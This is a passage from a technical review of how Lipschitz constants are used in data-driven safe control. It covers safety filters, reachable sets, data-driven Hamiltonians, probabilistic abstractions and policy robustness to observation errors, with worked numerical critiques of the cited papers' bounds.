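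The diameter c includes the difference between the inputs at the corners of a cell, because the proof uses a blend of those inputs for the states in between. If two neighbouring corners use inputs that differ by 1, c rises from 0.283 to 1.04 and the margin for exact data rises to 1.09. The joint constant weights a unit of input the same as a unit of state, although the cart's input constant is only 0.1. Separate constants for state and input would give a margin of 0.297 + 0.1 = 0.397. If only the joint constant is available, the engineer should favour solutions in which neighbouring corners use similar inputs.

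Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues demonstrate the method on two-dimensional systems, where a few hundred cells are enough. The method also optimises γ and W together, and their product makes the problem nonconvex, so the safe set it finds may be smaller than the best one.

### A filter that recomputes its constants

A barrier function requires a large computation before the system runs. The safety filter in *MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems* instead checks each input just before applying it. The filter uses a database of transitions that ended in safe states. At a new state x, it averages the inputs of the nearby transitions, giving more weight to closer ones, and predicts how far the next state can be from each neighbour's next state. For a time step T, the bound for coordinate i is

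δᵢ = (1 + T·Lᵢ)|xᵢ − x̄ᵢ| + T·Lᵤ‖u − ū‖,

where x̄ and ū are the neighbour's state and input. The input passes if, for every neighbour and coordinate, δᵢ is at most the distance from the neighbour's next state to the edge of the safe set. Otherwise the controller applies a conservative default input or retrains its policy at the current state.

To find Lᵢ, the filter shifts coordinate i by a very small amount, evaluates the dynamics again and divides the change in the dynamics by the shift. This gives the slope at the current state, but the bound needs to hold all the way to the neighbour. For example, the cart's drag term, 0.01·v·|v|, depends only on its speed v. At a standstill the measured slope is practically zero, so the filter predicts almost no difference in drag between the cart and a neighbour travelling at 5 metres per second, although the actual difference is 0.25 metres per second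 squared.

Adding Mr/2 to the slope, where M bounds the second derivative and r is the distance to the neighbour, would also correct this estimate. For the drag term, M = 0.02 and r = 5 give an average slope of 0.05 and a difference of 0.25, which is exact. Interval arithmetic over a box that contains both states would also give a valid constant.

The paper states that its local constants are only estimates and leaves global estimation, for "stronger guarantees", to future work. It describes the estimates as a source of conservatism and suggests refining them with interval analysis, but in the drag example the error is in the unsafe direction. The paper also presents the filter as working without a model or simulator, although evaluating the dynamics at a shifted state requires one.

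The formula for δᵢ has a separate problem, because it counts only the displacement in coordinate i itself. If the cart and its neighbour have the same position and input but their speeds differ by 0.5 metres per second, the formula predicts identical next positions. With a step of 0.1 seconds they differ by 5 centimetres. A valid bound adds the effects of all the coordinates:

|xᵢ − x̄ᵢ| + T·cᵢ(Σⱼ Lⱼ|xⱼ − x̄ⱼ| + Lᵤ‖u − ū‖) + 2T·wᵢ.

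The factor cᵢ undoes the scaling that the filter applies to output component i before taking the norm. The last term allows for a gust that differs from the one in the database.

In 1,000 simulated runs of an aircraft wing in turbulence, the wing's maximum vertical displacement averaged 6.9 millimetres under the controller with the filter and 8.0 millimetres under predictive control alone. This comparison measures performance, so it does not test the bounds. The missing effect of speed on position would also be hard to detect in this simulation, because it is only a few hundredths of a millimetre per one-millisecond step at the wing's typical vertical speed of 0.035 metres per second.

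Even with valid constants, passing the check shows only that the next state is safe. There may be no safe input from that state, whereas a barrier function ensures that there is one.

### Reachable sets from one trajectory

A reachable set contains every state the system could reach by a given time, so a controller can reject an input if the set touches an obstacle. Djeumou and colleagues compute such sets from a single short trajectory, using a separate Lipschitz constant for each component of the drift and the input matrix.

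Suppose the log for the paper's unicycle robot contains one exact record, at heading 0 with speed 1 and no turning. In that record, the robot moves at 1 metre per second along the first axis and 0 along the second. With the paper's loose constants, the sensitivity of each position component at this speed is 0.01 + 1.1 × 1 = 1.11, so at a heading of 0.2 radians each velocity component can differ from its recorded value by at most 1.11 × 0.2 = 0.22 metres per second. The velocity is then between 0.78 and 1.22 along the first axis and between −0.22 and 0.22 along the second. The true values are 0.98 and 0.20. If the heading stays at 0.2 for 0.1 seconds, these bounds place the robot within a box about 4 centimetres wide in each direction.

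This prediction depends on knowing that position has no effect on the robot's motion. Without that knowledge, the bound would grow with every metre travelled since the recording. Five metres from where the recording was made, the uncertainty in each component would exceed 5.5 metres per second, which would make the record useless.

The control-affine structure also lets the method predict the velocity under inputs that are absent from the log. Exact records at input speeds 1 and 2 from the same state determine the velocity at input speed 3, because the velocity is affine in the input once the state is fixed. A Lipschitz constant for the input would only place that velocity within a ball around the one in the nearest record.

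For longer predictions, each step starts from the whole set that the previous step reached, so the distances to the records grow and the set widens. Driving the vehicle supplies new records close to its current state, which shrink the set again. The guarantee covers only the computed horizon, unless the final set lies inside a region where another controller can keep the vehicle safe.

### The Data-Driven Hamiltonian

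If each input is checked only after a planner proposes it, the system can reach a state with no safe options. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability avoids this by computing the whole safe set. Let g(x) be the clearance at state x, positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The value V(x) is the smallest clearance the system reaches over some horizon when it starts at x and uses the best possible control. The safe set consists of the states where V is at least zero.

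A solver starts with V = g on a grid of states and extends the horizon in small steps of Δt. At each step it replaces V(x) with the smaller of g(x) and V(x) + Δt·H(x, p), where p is the gradient of V. The Hamiltonian,

H(x, p) = max over inputs u of p·f(x, u),

is the fastest rate at which any input can raise the value. The dynamics f enter the calculation only here, so a lower bound on H is enough to compute a conservative safe set.

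Choi, Strong and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data*, obtain that lower bound from recorded transitions. For each record i, they find the least favourable velocity in the ball or box around the recorded velocity vᵢ, and then they choose the record with the best result:

Ĥ(x, p) = maxᵢ min over v in the set around vᵢ of p·v.

The minimum has a closed form for both kinds of set. It is p·vᵢ − rᵢ‖p‖ for a ball of radius rᵢ and p·vᵢ − Σⱼ|pⱼ|lᵢⱼ for a box with half-widths lᵢⱼ.

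Suppose the cart is approaching an obstacle at 2 metres per second, and the value falls by 1 for each metre of progress and by 1 for each metre per second of speed. The log has two exact records. The first is full braking, at −4 metres per second squared, recorded 1.2 metres from the cart's current position at a speed of 2.5 metres per second. The second is half braking, at −2 metres per second squared, recorded at the cart's current position at a speed of 2.1 metres per second. The table gives the guaranteed rate of increase in the value for each record.

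| What the engineer knows | Full braking | Half braking | Chosen input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar constant | −0.34 | −0.24 | Half braking |
| Sensitivity matrix | 1.0 | −0.2 | Full braking |
| Matrix, and that position integrates speed | 2.0 | 0 | Full braking |

The last row matches the true rates. With the scalar constant, the controller brakes too gently because the ball around the more useful record also grows with the difference in position.

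Choi and colleagues prove that the computed safe set always lies inside the true one by treating the calculation as a game. One player chooses a recorded velocity, and an opponent adds any error that the constants allow. The true system corresponds to one of the opponent's strategies, so the opponent's best strategy does at least as much harm as the true system could.

The result is conservative because this opponent can choose a different error at every moment, even if no single Lipschitz function could produce all of them. The calculation also uses one record at a time, instead of the smaller overlap of the balls around several records with the same input, and the 2025 method considers only the inputs in the log. Knowledge of physical limits can help where data are scarce. For example, the engineer can cap the lander's acceleration at what its engines can produce, however far away the nearest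 record is.

#### Expanding a safe set in flight

Choi and colleagues tested the method on a simulated XV-15, an aircraft that tilts its rotors to change from hovering to forward flight. The state consisted of airspeed, flight-path angle and rotor tilt. The tests began inside a small set of states where a backup controller could keep the aircraft safe. In each round of flights, the aircraft explored the current safe set, switching to the safe input near its edge. The method then used the new data to enlarge the set.

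After 20 rounds and 430 one-second flights, the computed set covered 51.6 per cent of the volume of the true set. Every intermediate set lay inside the true set, and no flight was unsafe. Every safe trajectory ends in the backup controller's region, so the system stays safe beyond the one-second horizon. However, the sensitivity matrix came from estimates based on flight data, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of those estimates.

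The solver discarded records that never determined the Hamiltonian, which reduced their number from 43,000 to 4,294. Computing each set still took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor, with a grid of nearly a million points. Such a grid is impractical for a system with six state variables.

#### Noise and disturbances

Bajelani and colleagues replace the original sets with the ball and box that include noise terms, and their true Hamiltonian also accounts for the worst disturbance. For additive disturbances, the factor of two on the disturbance can vanish as the amount of data grows.

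Suppose gusts change the cart's acceleration by up to 0.1, so full braking at −4 guarantees only −3.9. If a gust helped the brakes during a logged trial, the recorded acceleration is −4.1, and adding the allowance of 0.2 gives exactly −3.9. If a gust opposed the brakes, the recorded acceleration is −3.9, and adding the allowance gives a weaker guarantee of −3.7. The method uses the record that gives the better guarantee. In a simulation with disturbances but no measurement noise, 500 short trajectories gave a safe set that matched the true one. The simulated random disturbances always took extreme values, which made such favourable records common.

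Measurement noise leaves a gap in the Hamiltonian that more data may not remove. Under the conditions of the convergence theorem, the remaining gap is Σᵢ|pᵢ|(Σⱼ Lᵢⱼσₓⱼ + σᵥᵢ).

The second test checks an existing controller for an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second, with errors of up to 0.2 metres in its estimated position and 2 degrees in its estimated heading. The set computed from 2,000 simulated trajectories lay inside the exact safe set, but missed some safe states because the calculation assumes the worst estimation errors can occur at every moment.

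#### Running costs

Safety is often one goal among several, such as saving fuel. Strong, Surya and colleagues extend the method to problems in which the controller minimises a cost c(x, u) that accumulates over time. Low values are now good, so the roles of maximum and minimum swap:

Ĥ(x, p) = min over inputs u of [c(x, u) + max over consistent velocities v of p·v].

For each candidate input, the inner maximum finds the velocity, among those consistent with the data and the constants, that would raise the future cost fastest. The outer minimum selects the input with the best worst case. Ĥ is never below the true Hamiltonian, so the computed cost is never below the true optimal cost. This computed cost is also an upper bound on the cost the controller will incur.

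The 2026 method can choose inputs that are not in the log, but this adds the penalty term Lᵘ‖u − ũ‖. To save time, it can do this only for the k most promising records, which the paper calls tightening. For a system with six states, it replaces the grid with a neural network that approximates the value. The network trains partly on simulated trajectories in which the system always follows the worst consistent velocity. The proof applies to the exact solution, so the network's approximation error weakens the guarantee.

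### The value of structure

Strong, Surya and colleagues ran the comparison on the cart's equations with four kinds of data. Each result in the table uses 500 exact samples and averages the cost over 1,000 starting states. The optimal cost is 2.96.

| Constants | Data from the optimal controller | The same with added noise | Random trajectories | Uniform random samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 4.67 | 3.50 | 7.06 | 3.74 |
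| Matrix | 4.73 | 3.25 | 6.45 | 3.19 |
| Scalar, 10 records tightened | 4.67 | 3.49 | 6.09 | 3.22 |
| Matrix, 10 records tightened | 4.62 | 3.21 | 5.11 | 2.97 |

With uniform samples and tightening, the Lipschitz matrix removes almost all of the gap to the optimal cost. With only 50 uniform samples, it reached a cost of 3.11, better than the scalar constant with 500. Without tightening, the matrix did slightly worse than the scalar on data from the optimal controller. For this system, the box given by the matrix always lies inside the ball given by the scalar, so the matrix gives a tighter bound on the cost. A tighter bound does not ensure a lower actual cost, because the controller plans for the worst system consistent with the data but runs on the real one.

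The kind of data mattered more than the form of the constant. The 500 samples from the optimal controller cover only two and a half trajectories, so they contain little information about other states and inputs. The matrices also contained an unusual amount of information about the system. Strong, Surya and colleagues set them to the absolute values of the system's own matrices, so only the sign of each entry was missing from a complete model.

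The lunar lander experiment used 30,000 uniform samples and the refined matrix with entries of 12. The costs below are averages over 20,000 starting states.

| Controller | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Trajectory optimisation with the true dynamics | 1.50 |
| Planning with a learned model | 1.52 to 1.54 |
| Neural value function with the true Hamiltonian | 1.54 |
| Data-Driven Hamiltonian, three integrators known | 1.62 |
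| Data-Driven Hamiltonian, integrators unknown | 1.71 |
| Data-Driven Hamiltonian, no simulated worst-case trajectories | 2.37 |

Knowing the three integrators reduced the gap to the reference from 0.21 to 0.12. It also explains how 30,000 samples can be enough in six dimensions, because only differences in tilt then widen the box. About 950 samples are within 0.1 radians of any given tilt, each with a different input. The learned model performed slightly better but had no bound on its error away from the data.

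A single scalar constant can be very conservative even when it is correct. In *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction*, Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026) computed scalar constants from the true dynamics of two systems with two states each. With 100 exact observations of one system, the Lipschitz method recovered 51.3 per cent of the true safe set. With 50 observations of the other, a random polynomial system, it recovered 11.4 per cent. Their Gaussian process version recovered 68 to 79 per cent of the first set and, with the best kernel, 92.4 per cent of the second, but its guarantee is probabilistic.

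Part of this difference comes from using a single constant, 6.63, that covers the worst input. The polynomial system's sensitivity to the state depends only on the input, so a separate constant for each recorded input would have been equally valid and usually smaller. Oh and colleagues also allowed any input in their own version but only recorded inputs in the Lipschitz version.

### The cost of a wrong constant

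With exact data, doubling a constant has the same effect on the ball or box as doubling the distance to every record. The table shows the losses that Strong, Surya and colleagues measured on each dataset, again with 500 samples and 10 tightened records.

| Data | Correct constants | Doubled | Quadrupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal controller | 4.62 | 5.19 (+12%) | 5.53 (+20%) |
| Optimal controller with noise | 3.21 | 3.35 (+4%) | 3.53 (+10%) |
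| Random trajectories | 5.11 | 6.84 (+34%) | 8.24 (+61%) |
| Uniform random samples | 2.97 | 3.28 (+10%) | 3.68 (+24%) |

On uniform samples, doubling the constants worsened the result more than discarding 90 per cent of the data, which left 50 samples and gave 3.11 with the correct constants. The controller still worked in every case, so an engineer who is unsure of a constant can overestimate it if the log is dense enough.

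The experiments did not test the effect of underestimating a constant, but the lander illustrates the danger. An engineer might use the tilt sensitivity of 1.62 from flights near hover, with a log that also contains one record of full main thrust with the lander upright. For the same thrust at a tilt of 0.5 radians, the method would then allow for a horizontal acceleration of at most 0.81. The actual value is 4.31, so the lander could leave a set that the engineer had calculated to be safe.

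The engineer can keep testing the constants during operation by checking whether each new state falls inside the set predicted from earlier records. But the warning comes only after the lander has reached a state outside that set, so the controller needs enough clearance left to recover.

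## Using the constants for probability guarantees and policy certificates

A worst-case guarantee requires bounded disturbances, but Gaussian gusts are unbounded. A long enough run of strong gusts can push the cart out of any bounded safe set, so the engineer has to bound the probability of failure instead. The usual method computes this probability on a finite abstraction of the continuous system and uses a Lipschitz constant to bound the approximation error.

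### From a noisy system to a table of intervals

The engineer first divides the state space into cells. The probability of moving from one cell to another in a single step depends on where in the first cell the system starts, so the engineer records the smallest and largest values of this probability for each pair of cells and each control input. The result is an interval Markov decision process, a model with finitely many states in which the controller chooses an input at each state and the next state is random, with probabilities known only to within an interval.

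Suppose the system has to reach a target within T steps without first entering an obstacle. Let pₖ(q) be the probability of success that the controller can guarantee from cell q with k steps left. It is 1 in the target and 0 in the obstacle, and it is 0 everywhere else when k = 0. In all other cases,

pₖ(q) = max over inputs, min over θ, of Σ θ(q′) pₖ₋₁(q′),

where the sum runs over the next cells q′, and θ is any probability distribution that respects the intervals. Replacing the minimum with a maximum gives an upper bound on the probability of success.

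For example, suppose one step leads to the obstacle with probability 0.1 to 0.3, to the target with probability 0.4 to 0.6, and to a third cell with probability 0.2 to 0.5. From the third cell, the chance of success is 0.5. The lower bounds add up to 0.7, which leaves 0.3 to distribute. To find the minimum chance of success, the engineer assigns this remainder to the worst outcomes first, which raises the obstacle to 0.3 and the third cell to 0.3. The guaranteed chance of success is then 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55. Starting with the best outcome instead gives an upper bound of 0.75.

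If the interval endpoints are the true minima and maxima, these results hold without any Lipschitz constant. But a cell contains infinitely many states, so the engineer usually needs a constant to bound the minimum and maximum from a few evaluations. With the constant, the engineer can also tell before any computation how small the cells have to be.

### The discretization error

Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the transition density, δ the diameter of a cell and V the volume of the region. For two starting states in the same cell, the densities differ by at most Lδ at every next state. The probabilities of landing in a particular cell of volume v therefore differ by at most Lδv. Summing these differences over all cells gives at most LδV, since leaving the region counts as failure and contributes nothing.

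This is the error from one step. The errors from later steps enter as an average over the next states, so they cannot grow on the way back to the start. Each step adds at most LδV, and the total satisfies

error ≤ T · δ · L · V.

Zhang and Soudjani use a two-dimensional Gaussian system with L = 0.1931 as a test. On a square with sides of 2 and volume 4, for five steps and a target error of 0.05, the formula gives δ = 0.05/(5 × 0.1931 × 4), or about 0.013. If δ is the side of a square cell, the region needs about 155 cells along each side, or 24,000 in total. The table of intervals then has about 576 million pairs of cells for each input.

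However, this count uses mismatched norms. It measures each square cell by its side, which is its diameter in the maximum norm, but L is the largest partial derivative. Because the theorem does not specify the norm of δ, the safe choice with this L is the 1-norm diameter, which is twice the side. The sides then have to shrink to 0.0065, and the number of cells rises to 95,000. For the maximum norm, the correct constant is 0.216, so sides of 0.0129 give an error bound of 0.056 instead of 0.05. Reducing the bound to 0.05 with this constant requires sides of 0.0116 and about 30,000 cells.

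Zhang and Soudjani state their theorem for an abstraction that takes its probabilities from one representative point in each cell, although the argument above also covers intervals. The engineer can halve the error by choosing the centre of each cell as its representative point, because no state is then more than half a diameter away. The cells can then be twice as wide for the same error, which reduces their number by a factor of four in two dimensions and 64 in six.

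### Replacing the volume with total variation

The total variation constant α removes the volume from the formula. The chance of success in the remaining steps is a function of the next state with values between 0 and 1. Its average under two distributions can differ by at most their total variation distance, so each step adds at most αδ and

error ≤ T · δ · α.

For the same system, α is 0.892 in the maximum norm, and LV is 0.216 × 4 = 0.863. The two bounds are almost equal because the sides of the region are two standard deviations long, and total variation starts to give the tighter bound when the sides are longer than about that.

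The difference grows quickly with the size of the region. On a square with sides of 10, the density bound requires about 470 million cells, and the total variation bound requires 800,000. This matters when the state has no natural limits, because the engineer has to choose where to cut off the state space. *Quantitative Approximation of the Probability Distribution of a Markov Process* gives a procedure for choosing the cutoff in a scalar system ax + b with Gaussian noise. The engineer takes the lower and upper limits on the state at one step, multiplies both by a, adds b, and moves each outward by a chosen number of standard deviations to get the limits for the next step. With four standard deviations, each step discards a probability of at most 0.00006. Widening the region increases the density bound but does not affect the total variation bound for a given cell size.

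The total variation formula applies to representative points, and an interval abstraction can be somewhat looser. Each interval can reach its extreme at a different state in the cell, so the intervals together allow distributions that no single state produces. For small cells in two dimensions, with unit Gaussian noise around the current state, this raises the constant from 0.399 to 0.627 in the Euclidean norm.

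### Cells with different sides

With per-dimension constants Lⱼ and cell sides sⱼ, the error is at most T · V · Σⱼ Lⱼsⱼ, and the number of cells is V divided by the product of the sides. To use the fewest cells for a fixed error bound, the engineer maximizes the product of the sides while holding Σⱼ Lⱼsⱼ fixed. Positive numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are all equal, so every Lⱼsⱼ should be the same, which makes each side inversely proportional to its constant.

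Compared with equal sides, this choice multiplies the number of cells by

dᵈ · (L₁ · L₂ ⋯ L_d) / (L₁ + L₂ + … + L_d)ᵈ.

The factor is 0.89 for constants of 0.193 and 0.097, a reduction of 11 per cent, and 0.19 for constants of 0.193 and 0.01, a reduction of 81 per cent. If a coordinate has no effect on the next state, its constant is zero and the engineer has to divide that coordinate only at the boundaries of the target and the obstacles.

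Even the sum Σⱼ Lⱼsⱼ can overestimate the change in density, because the density may be most sensitive to different coordinates at different next states. In the Gaussian example, the exact change for small cells is at most 0.0965·√((2s₁)² + s₂²). The table compares the choices for five steps and an error of 0.05.

| Bound used | Cell sides | Number of cells |
|---|---|---|
| Largest constant times the side (mismatched norms) | 0.0129 × 0.0129 | 24,000, with an error of up to 0.056 |
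| Largest constant times the 1-norm diameter | 0.0065 × 0.0065 | 95,000 |
| Per-dimension constants, square cells | 0.0086 × 0.0086 | 54,000 |
| Per-dimension constants, best sides | 0.0065 × 0.0129 | 48,000 |
| Exact density bound, square cells | 0.0116 × 0.0116 | 30,000 |
| Exact density bound, best sides | 0.0092 × 0.0183 | 24,000 |
| Total variation, square cells | 0.0112 × 0.0112 | 32,000 |

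The best cells for the exact bound bring the number back to 24,000, this time with a valid guarantee.

### When the probabilities come from data

If the system is unknown, the engineer has to estimate the transition probabilities as well as the constant. Zhang and Soudjani integrate their kernel estimate of the density over each cell and take the smallest and largest results as the interval. Their verification theorem bounds the difference between the true probability of success and the computed one by

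T · δ · B · V + T · n · ε̄,

where B is an upper bound on the density constant, n is the number of cells and ε̄ is the largest error in any transition probability. The bound holds with a chosen confidence when the sample is large.

The error for a cell is the error in the density integrated over that cell, so it shrinks with the cell's volume. This roughly offsets the growth of n in the second term as the cells get smaller. With equal cells, n · ε̄ is roughly V times the largest error in the density. For five steps on a region of volume 4, keeping the second term below 0.05 requires the density to be accurate to 0.0025, which is 1.6 per cent of its peak in the Gaussian example.

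The stated confidence covers the transition probabilities but not B. If the estimate of B is below the true constant, the first term is too small. Also, the estimated intervals describe how the estimated probability varies within a cell, so the true probability may lie outside them. To get a sound table, an engineer should extend each interval by ε̄ at both ends.

#### The bistable switch

Zhang and Soudjani test the whole procedure on the bistable switch with Gaussian noise of variance 0.1. The state must reach a square with corners at (0.9, 0.9) and (1, 1) within five steps, without first entering a small rectangle near the middle of the unit square. The cell parameter δ is 0.1. As the sample grows from 20,000 to 50,000 to 100,000 transitions, the computed probabilities move closer to those of the original system. The largest difference between the two increases with the horizon, as the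 theorem predicts.

In a second test, the controller can add either 0 or 0.15 to the first state. The policy computed from 50,000 transitions is closer than the policy computed from 20,000 to the one computed from the true model. More data also reduce the error when Cauchy noise replaces the Gaussian noise.

These results are consistent with the direction of the theorem but do not test the size of its bound. The larger density constant of the switch is 3.02, so on the unit square the discretization term alone is 5 × 0.1 × 3.02 = 1.5, which exceeds the largest possible difference between two probabilities, 1. The total variation bound with central representative points gives 0.45. Reducing this to 0.05 would require cells with sides of about 0.011, or about 8,000 cells instead of 100.

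A simpler test also contains a discrepancy. It estimates the probability that the two-dimensional Gaussian system moves from the state (0.5, 0.5) into the unit square. Zhang and Soudjani give the true value as 0.1484, but their equations give 0.341 × 0.383 = 0.131.

The bound grows in proportion to T, so it gives no guarantee for a requirement without a time limit. Zhang and Soudjani note that such requirements need further assumptions about the system's structure.

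### Counting transitions

A simpler way to estimate the probabilities is to run the system many times from one point in each cell and count where it lands. *Constructing MDP Abstractions Using Data with Formal Guarantees* (Lavaei, Soudjani and colleagues, 2022) uses Chebyshev's inequality to choose the number of runs. Estimating one probability to within ε̄ with confidence 1 − β takes 1/(4βε̄²) runs. The resulting error in the probability of success is at most 2Tnε̄.

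This formula quickly becomes impractical. For three steps, 400 cells and an error of 0.2, ε̄ has to be 0.00008. Estimating each probability that accurately with 95 per cent confidence takes 720 million runs per cell and input. The confidence in the whole table is lower, because the chances of error in its 160,000 entries add up.

Most of this cost comes from assuming that every count has its largest error in the most harmful direction. With probability at least 1 − β, the total variation distance between the counted distribution over n cells and the true one is at most

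½√(n/G) + √(ln(1/β)/(2G)),

where G is the number of runs. For the same 400 cells, about 33,000 runs per cell and input give 95 per cent confidence in every row of the table at once.

Zhang and Soudjani compare counting with their density estimate on a system with Cauchy noise and a three-step requirement. With 100 cells and 500 runs per cell, counting has ε̄ = 0.1, so its guaranteed error bound is 2 × 3 × 100 × 0.1 = 60, which is useless because an error in a probability can't exceed 1. Both methods have measured errors far below this bound, and the density estimate's errors are consistently smaller than those of counting. A kernel estimate pools data from neighbouring cells, while counting treats each cell separately.

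#### A bound on the distance between trajectories

Counting does not account for the difference between a representative point and the rest of its cell. Lavaei and colleagues handle this with a stochastic bisimulation function, which measures how far the real state is from the state of the abstraction. If the function's expected value grows by at most ψ per step, a standard inequality for random processes bounds the probability that the distance between the two states ever exceeds a chosen value.

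They look for such a function by checking its conditions at randomly sampled states. A Lipschitz constant of the conditions extends the result to the states in between, and computing it requires constants for the transition map. For a simulated jet-engine compressor with two state variables, the Lipschitz constant of the conditions is 9.39, and the method needs 553,559 sampled states with 783 noise samples for each. With the same constants and six state variables, the number of sampled states would rise to about 10¹⁵.

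Lavaei and colleagues conclude that the two states stay within 0.7 of each other for five steps with at least 90 per cent probability, at 98 per cent confidence. Their printed coefficients do not support this. Their function is 16 plus a hundredth of the squared distance between the states, and one condition requires it to be at least *a* times that squared distance throughout the square of allowed states. When the states are at opposite corners, this limits *a* to about 8. The bound on the failure probability is then (16 + 5 × 0.047)/(8 × 0.7²), or about 4, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. Even if the states did stay within 0.7 of each other, that would not help meet the safety requirement, because every point in the safe square is within 0.5 of its edge.

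### Kernel embeddings

Gracia and Lahijanian limit each next-state distribution as a whole instead of giving each cell its own probability interval. Each distribution's kernel embedding must be within ε of the learned one, where ε is the sum of the errors from learning the embedding, from its variation within the starting cell, and from treating all the probability in a destination cell as if it were at the cell's centre. Finding the worst allowed distribution is a convex optimisation problem with a quadratic constraint.

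Their test case is a temperature controller whose single state must stay between 19 and 22 degrees for 15 steps. They use 7,000 samples per input and check the result with simulations.

| Cells | Average guaranteed probability | Average simulated probability | Total computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0.064 | 0.991 | 0.7 minutes |
| 100 | 0.300 | 0.992 | 1.9 minutes |
| 500 | 0.612 | 0.989 | 37 minutes |
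| 1,000 | 0.712 | 0.990 | 242 minutes |

The guarantee improves steadily, but smaller cells will eventually stop helping because they do not reduce the learning error. If 1,000 cells divide the 6-degree range evenly, the error from using their centres is about 0.03, and the learning error in that row is 0.035. Gracia and Lahijanian's explicit formula gives a learning error of at least 0.12, even with 7,000 samples at every grid point. The guarantees in the table therefore depend on a smaller learning error than can be proved with that formula.

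Knowing the noise would help considerably. Its standard deviation in this test is 0.15, so for a map with slope at most 1 the total variation constant is 2.66. With 1,000 cells and central representative points, the discretization error over 15 steps would be 15 × 2.66 × 0.003 = 0.12, less than half the gap in the last row.

### A policy that receives the wrong state

A discretized controller treats all the states in a cell as the same. A faulty or manipulated sensor has a similar effect, because the controller chooses an input for a state slightly different from the true one. *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets* (Chen, Liu and Katz, 2026) bounds how much this changes the states that a system visits.

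They consider a policy that chooses inputs from observed states, with each observed coordinate wrong by at most r. Their measure of where the system spends its time is a discounted distribution, in which step t has a weight proportional to γᵗ. With γ = 0.99, the average weight falls about 100 steps ahead. Their lemma states that the total variation distance between the visited states with and without the errors is at most

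γ · L_P · L_π · r / (2(1 − γ)).

Here L_π is the policy's Lipschitz constant, which bounds how much the chosen input changes per unit change in the observation. L_P is the Lipschitz constant of the next-state distribution with respect to the input.

In one step, an observation error of r moves the input by at most L_π · r, which changes the distribution of the next state by at most L_P · L_π · r/2 in total variation. Applying the same random rule to two distributions cannot increase their distance, so the distance D between the two discounted distributions satisfies D ≤ γ(L_P · L_π · r/2 + D). Solving for D proves the lemma.

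The denominator contains a factor of 2 because Chen and colleagues define L_P with the 1-norm between distributions, which is twice the total variation distance. An engineer therefore has to double the total variation constants from the noise formula. For the cart's speed, with B = 0.1 and σ = 0.05, the total variation constant is 0.798, so L_P is about 1.6.

With γ = 0.99 and L_π = 1, the bound is 79r. It reaches 1, and becomes useless, at r = 0.013, a speedometer error of 1.3 centimetres per second. At r = 0.001 the bound is 0.079, so if the cart spends 1 per cent of its discounted time above the speed limit with a perfect sensor, it spends at most 8.9 per cent above it with the faulty one. For γ = 0.9, the bound stays below 1 up to r = 0.14.

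For some errors the bound is very loose. Suppose the policy is u = −v, which keeps the cart near a standstill, and the speedometer always reads r too high. The cart's speed then settles around −r, and its distribution shifts by at most 3.5r in total variation, less than a twentieth of the bound. The lemma allows for errors accumulating across steps, but here the feedback keeps removing the effect of old ones.

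A similar argument certifies safety over a fixed number of steps. Each step adds at most α · L_π · r to the total variation distance between whole trajectories, where α is now the input constant of 0.798. The probability of any failure within T steps therefore changes by at most T · α · L_π · r. For 100 steps and r = 0.001, this bound is 0.08.

#### Conditions on the noise and the policy

The lemma requires process noise that covers every effect of the input. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that continuous control tasks often violate their assumption about the transitions. Their experiments use MuJoCo, a physics simulator with deterministic steps, for which no finite L_P exists, so the lemma only motivates their method.

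Randomness in the policy can replace the missing process noise. If the policy adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σₐ to a single input, an observation error of r changes the input distribution by at most 0.399 · L_π · r/σₐ in total variation. Passing the input through the dynamics cannot increase this distance, however abrupt the dynamics are. With σₐ = 0.5 and L_π = 1, the change per step is at most 0.798r, the same as for the cart. The certificate then holds only if the deployed policy keeps adding this noise.

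A controller that maintains a belief about the state needs a different calculation, because one wrong measurement also affects later beliefs. Demirci and colleagues prove that the distance between two belief-update rules is at most the sum of the total variation distances between their sensor models and between their transition models. They also show that a Wasserstein distance cannot replace total variation for the sensor. Measurement noise therefore helps, because it reduces the total variation distance that a small shift in the measurement causes. If the sensor has Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.04, a shift of 0.01 changes its distribution by 0.1 in total variation.

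### A different tolerance for each sensor

A single r gives an error of 0.1 metres in position the same weight as an error of 0.1 radians per second in a rotation rate. Chen and colleagues show that this can be misleading, using a simulated one-legged robot called the Hopper. Its policy earns an average total reward of 3,548 with correct observations. Adding 0.4 to the observed torso angle barely changes the reward (3,584), but adding 0.4 to the observed torso angular velocity reduces it to 415.

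Per-dimension constants lead directly to separate tolerances. Let Kₗⱼ bound how much input l changes per unit of error in observed coordinate j, and let αₗ be the total variation constant for that input. The change in the probability of failure over T steps is then at most

T · Σⱼ wⱼrⱼ, where wⱼ = Σₗ αₗKₗⱼ.

This has the same form as the discretization error, so the box of allowed errors has the largest volume when each rⱼ is inversely proportional to wⱼ. Suppose a vehicle has one input, noise reaches every state, and α = 0.8. Its policy changes the input by 0.2 per metre of position error and by 1 per metre per second of speed error. For 100 steps and a total change of 0.08, the tolerances that give the largest box are 2.5 millimetres in position and 0.5 millimetres per second in speed. If the two tolerances had to be numerically equal, they would be 0.83 millimetres and 0.83 millimetres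 per second.

Chen and colleagues choose the tolerances from the policy's reward instead. They look for the largest set of observation errors that reduces the discounted reward by no more than a chosen amount. The set changes with the state, so a robot that is about to fall can have smaller tolerances than one that is standing firmly. They approximate the loss of reward near each state with a quadratic function of the observation errors. The resulting tolerance for coordinate i is

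rᵢ = (κ − |gᵢ|)/Mᵢ,

where gᵢ is the slope of the loss, Mᵢ bounds its curvature, and κ is one number for all states, computed from trajectories without errors. The curvature includes a penalty on changes in the policy's behaviour, to compensate for using the states visited without errors. The penalty's weight differs for each robot and training method, and Chen and colleagues set it empirically.

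The experiments covered three simulated robots and four training methods. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and SA-PPO-SGLD and ATLA-PPO are versions that train the policy to resist observation errors. For some combinations of robot and method, the table shows the largest loss of discounted reward under four kinds of attack.

| Robot and training method | Same tolerance of 0.1 for every coordinate | Target loss of 20 | Target loss of 40 |
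|---|---|---|---|
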